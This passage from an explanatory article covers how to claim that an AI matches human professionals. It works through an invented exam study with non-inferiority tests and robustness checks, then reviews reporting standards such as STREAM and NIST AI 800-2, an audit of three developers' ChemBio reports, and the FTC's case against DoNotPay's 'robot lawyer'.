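| Text only (480) | 77.0 | 79.5 | +2.5 | −1.3 to +6.3 |
| With an exhibit (120) | 72.0 | 58.0 | −14.0 | −21.3 to −6.7 |

The interval for exhibit items lies entirely below −5, so under the plan the researchers can't make the claim about the whole exam. The average difference of −0.8 is still correct and belongs in the paper. But it depends on exhibits making up a fifth of the exam, and professionals may use exhibits more often than that at work.

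The researchers also repeat the main analysis under assumptions less favorable to the AI. People in the study had averaged 76.6 on the real exam, slightly more than the 76.0 they scored here. Some drop is normal because a group selected for passing will have been a little lucky, but they may also have forgotten things or tried less hard. A web search finds close matches on revision sites for 18 of the 600 items, and the AI got 95% of those right, compared with 86% for people. The written answers on which the markers disagreed could also have been marked the other way.

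| Analysis | Difference | 95% interval | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.6 | Yes |
| People get their average from the real exam | −1.4 | −4.8 to +2.0 | Yes |
| Without the 18 items found online | −1.1 | −4.6 to +2.4 | Yes |
| Every disputed answer decided against the AI | −1.3 | −4.8 to +2.1 | Yes |
| Exhibits make up 25% of the exam | −1.6 | −5.1 to +1.8 | No |

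Each of the middle three changes is harmless alone, but together they bring the difference to about −2.2 and the lower limit to −5.7. A sceptic could reasonably have rejected the original claim for that reason alone. The text-only result is much more robust, since the same three changes leave its lower limit at about −3.

The researchers therefore write, "On text-only items from four unseen forms, without reference materials, the system averaged no more than five points below newly licensed professionals. On items with exhibits, it averaged 14 points below them." The second sentence has to stay with the first because otherwise the researchers would have produced a match by leaving out the items on which the AI did badly.

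### How much can the wording claim?

Most studies have less evidence than this one. The table uses the same invented exam to show the strongest wording that each kind of evidence allows.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| Raw score on a public form | "The system got 75% of the items on this published form right." |
| Score on one unseen form, with the official pass mark | "The system passed this form." |
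| Scores on four unseen forms, but no human sample | "The system's average on this exam is probably between 72% and 79%." |
| Score on an unseen form, with the percentile table for that sitting | "The system's score would have been at the 55th percentile of candidates at that sitting." |
| People and AI on the same forms under stated conditions, but no margin set in advance | "The system averaged 0.8 points below these people, with a 95% interval from 4.2 below to 2.6 above." |
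| Planned non-inferiority test passed, but the check on exhibits failed | "The system is no more than five points below newly licensed professionals on text-only items, but about 14 points below on items with exhibits." |
| Planned test and all checks passed | "The system is no more than five points below newly licensed professionals on this exam." |
| The same result from a second team, with new forms and new people | "Two independent studies found the system no more than five points below newly licensed professionals on this exam." |

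None of this evidence supports the claim that the system can do the job. The last row also requires a separate team, because results that share tasks and methods can share errors. A second result from the same programme is therefore not an independent replication. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 published measurements relevant to AI progress, and 52 came from one METR programme.

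Readers often have only a published score and an official percentile table, as with GPT-4 and the bar exam, but they can still estimate a range of percentiles. Suppose a company reports a score of 75% on one 150-item form. Because the score depends partly on which items were chosen, its 95% interval is about 68% to 82%. If the table puts 68 at the 40th percentile, 75 at the 55th and 82 at the 69th, a defensible statement is "around the 55th percentile of all candidates, and plausibly anywhere from the 40th to the 69th".

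As with GPT-4, the pass rate then lets us compare the model with candidates who passed. If 25% failed, the 55th percentile among all candidates becomes the 40th among those who passed, since (55 − 25)/0.75 = 40, and the range becomes the 20th to the 59th. This works only if that score alone determines who passes, and if the table comes from the same sitting or one with similar candidates.

Calculations made after the test can't show whether the model had seen the questions, or make up for not setting a margin in advance. If the test form was public, the statement needs to include the words "assuming it hadn't seen the questions". A reader who can get the model's answers to each item can also check, for example, whether the model failed a whole category.

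### What guidance says about human baselines

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A developer that uses a human baseline should describe the participants and how it recruited them, give statistics for their performance, explain how their test differed from the AI's, and say how it got them to perform well. If a human baseline wasn't suitable or feasible, the developer should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

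STREAM's checklist includes no margin for deciding whether AI and human scores match. Its closest requirement is to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which findings would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone registered those findings in advance. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer usually hopes to show that the model is worse than experts. An inflated human score therefore makes the model look safer, whereas in the exam study it would have made the AI look less capable.

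In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmarks that software runs and marks automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) says the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the advice on qualified claims. It adds that such claims should distinguish AI that works alone from AI that assists a person, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system nobody checks.

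The guidance on human baselines from NIST and its partners is more general than STREAM's. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls validated human baselines "beneficial" and recommends that they be statistically robust. Ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, developed it partly from the NIST draft. *Best Practice* does not cover tests of whether AI can perform specialised tasks at a professional level, which is close to what the exam study attempts. In a NIST blog post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman go further and call baselines necessary for interpreting results accurately, but they list the choice of a suitable baseline as an open question.

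In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) instead build standard records from results that others have already published. Their framework, based on a review of 52 papers, includes baselines among the things to settle before a test. But the records include only items likely to appear in published material, and commitments made before a test go in linked preregistrations. A card may therefore show that a human baseline is missing, but nobody can create that baseline from the published record.

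The cards covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A study with a five-point margin therefore has to fix its settings carefully, because changing the tester can move a score by about that much.

The most directly relevant checklist is in *Position*, the paper on human baselines (two earlier papers share that short title). It covers how to design, run and report a baseline. Applying it to 115 published baselines revealed shortcomings in their rigour and documentation.

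### An audit of three developers

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would have shown the conclusions to be wrong.

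Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest, because the developers had different strengths. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and Reed and colleagues judged that it was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

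That correction is useful, but it doesn't show that Gemini matched experts on the other three, since an uncertain difference can be large. The experts also took a harder version of a virology test than Gemini did. They had to pick every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. The format affects scores on this test a lot. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 35% and 44% on the harder one. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch under their chart, as STREAM recommends.

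The audit covers only three reports, all published before STREAM, and developers may well report more now. All three auditors also helped write the standard. They let the companies comment on the assessments, and they chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report was probably worse.

### The "robot lawyer"

Guidance like this is voluntary, but US law requires companies to have evidence for what they advertise. DoNotPay sold an online service, which it called "the world's first robot lawyer", that offered to draft legal letters and contracts and prepare cases for small claims courts. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued a complaint and an order against the company.

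The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* alleges that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It also alleges that employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and that the company had not hired any lawyers to do so. DoNotPay's website attributed a glowing comparison with human lawyers to the Los Angeles Times, but the quote came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own writing.

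The FTC's order bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer or any other professional unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". Tests or other evidence meet this standard only if they draw on the expertise of professionals in the field, and if qualified people produced and evaluated them objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The order lasts 20 years. It also requires the company to keep any tests or complaints that cast doubt on its claims, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and pay $193,000. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

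The FTC's order binds only DoNotPay and doesn't specify a sample size or a margin. A good bar exam score probably wouldn't have been enough evidence that the service "works like a human lawyer". According to the FTC, the service asked an assault victim for a short phrase about the incident and produced a half-page demand letter. A lawyer would have asked what happened, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a system would ask such questions.

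### Cost and speed

Almost all the expense of a study like the invented one comes from the human side, and the human data don't have to be collected again for every model. This addresses the objection that such a study costs too much and that a new model will be out before it's finished. Paying 240 people $400 each comes to $96,000, before bonuses, markers and staff, while 3,000 AI answers at a dollar each would cost $3,000.

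If the exam board keeps the four forms secret and stores every person's answer to every item, the next model can be tested on the same forms for a few thousand dollars. NIST's programme already provides part of what this requires, because it runs tests on secret data, but it has no human scores. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST plans to add language tasks.

Reusing the forms risks a leak each time a model takes them over the internet, and if the 240 people happened to be unusually weak, every model compared with them would benefit. Professional knowledge also changes. The board could replace one form a year and give the new one to a fresh group along with some old items, which would show whether people or the questions had changed. Costa wants human baselines to be reported with details such as who took part, what tools and time they had, and whom the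 researchers excluded, so that nobody treats one old score as a permanent fact about people.

Researchers can reduce the cost of the first study with a sequential design, which lets them check the results partway through and possibly stop early. If they used the ordinary 95% interval at both checks, an AI exactly five points worse than people would wrongly pass about 4% of the time instead of 2.5%, so they need a stricter rule for stopping early. One standard rule replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.80 halfway through and 1.98 at the end. To stop after two forms and 120 people, the invented study would have needed the AI to be about two points ahead. The AI was only 0.65 points ahead, so testing would have continued, and it would still have passed at the end. An AI that was truly four points better than people would have had about an 80% chance of finishing at half the cost.

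Adaptive testing, which picks each item based on the test taker's earlier answers, can also reduce the number of items needed. It is riskier here because it relies on item difficulties estimated from people, and the exhibit items were much harder for the AI than those estimates would predict.

A result about a model version identified by its date stays true of that version, though it becomes less interesting when a better one appears. Researchers can reuse the stored human data to test the new model in days. They shouldn't assume that it passes because the old one did, since an update can improve some skills and damage others.

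Many users also don't need the full claim. A company that only wants to say its system would pass the exam doesn't need a human sample. If the system scores 75% on one unseen form of 150 items, the lower end of the 95% interval is 68%, which is above the pass mark of 60%.
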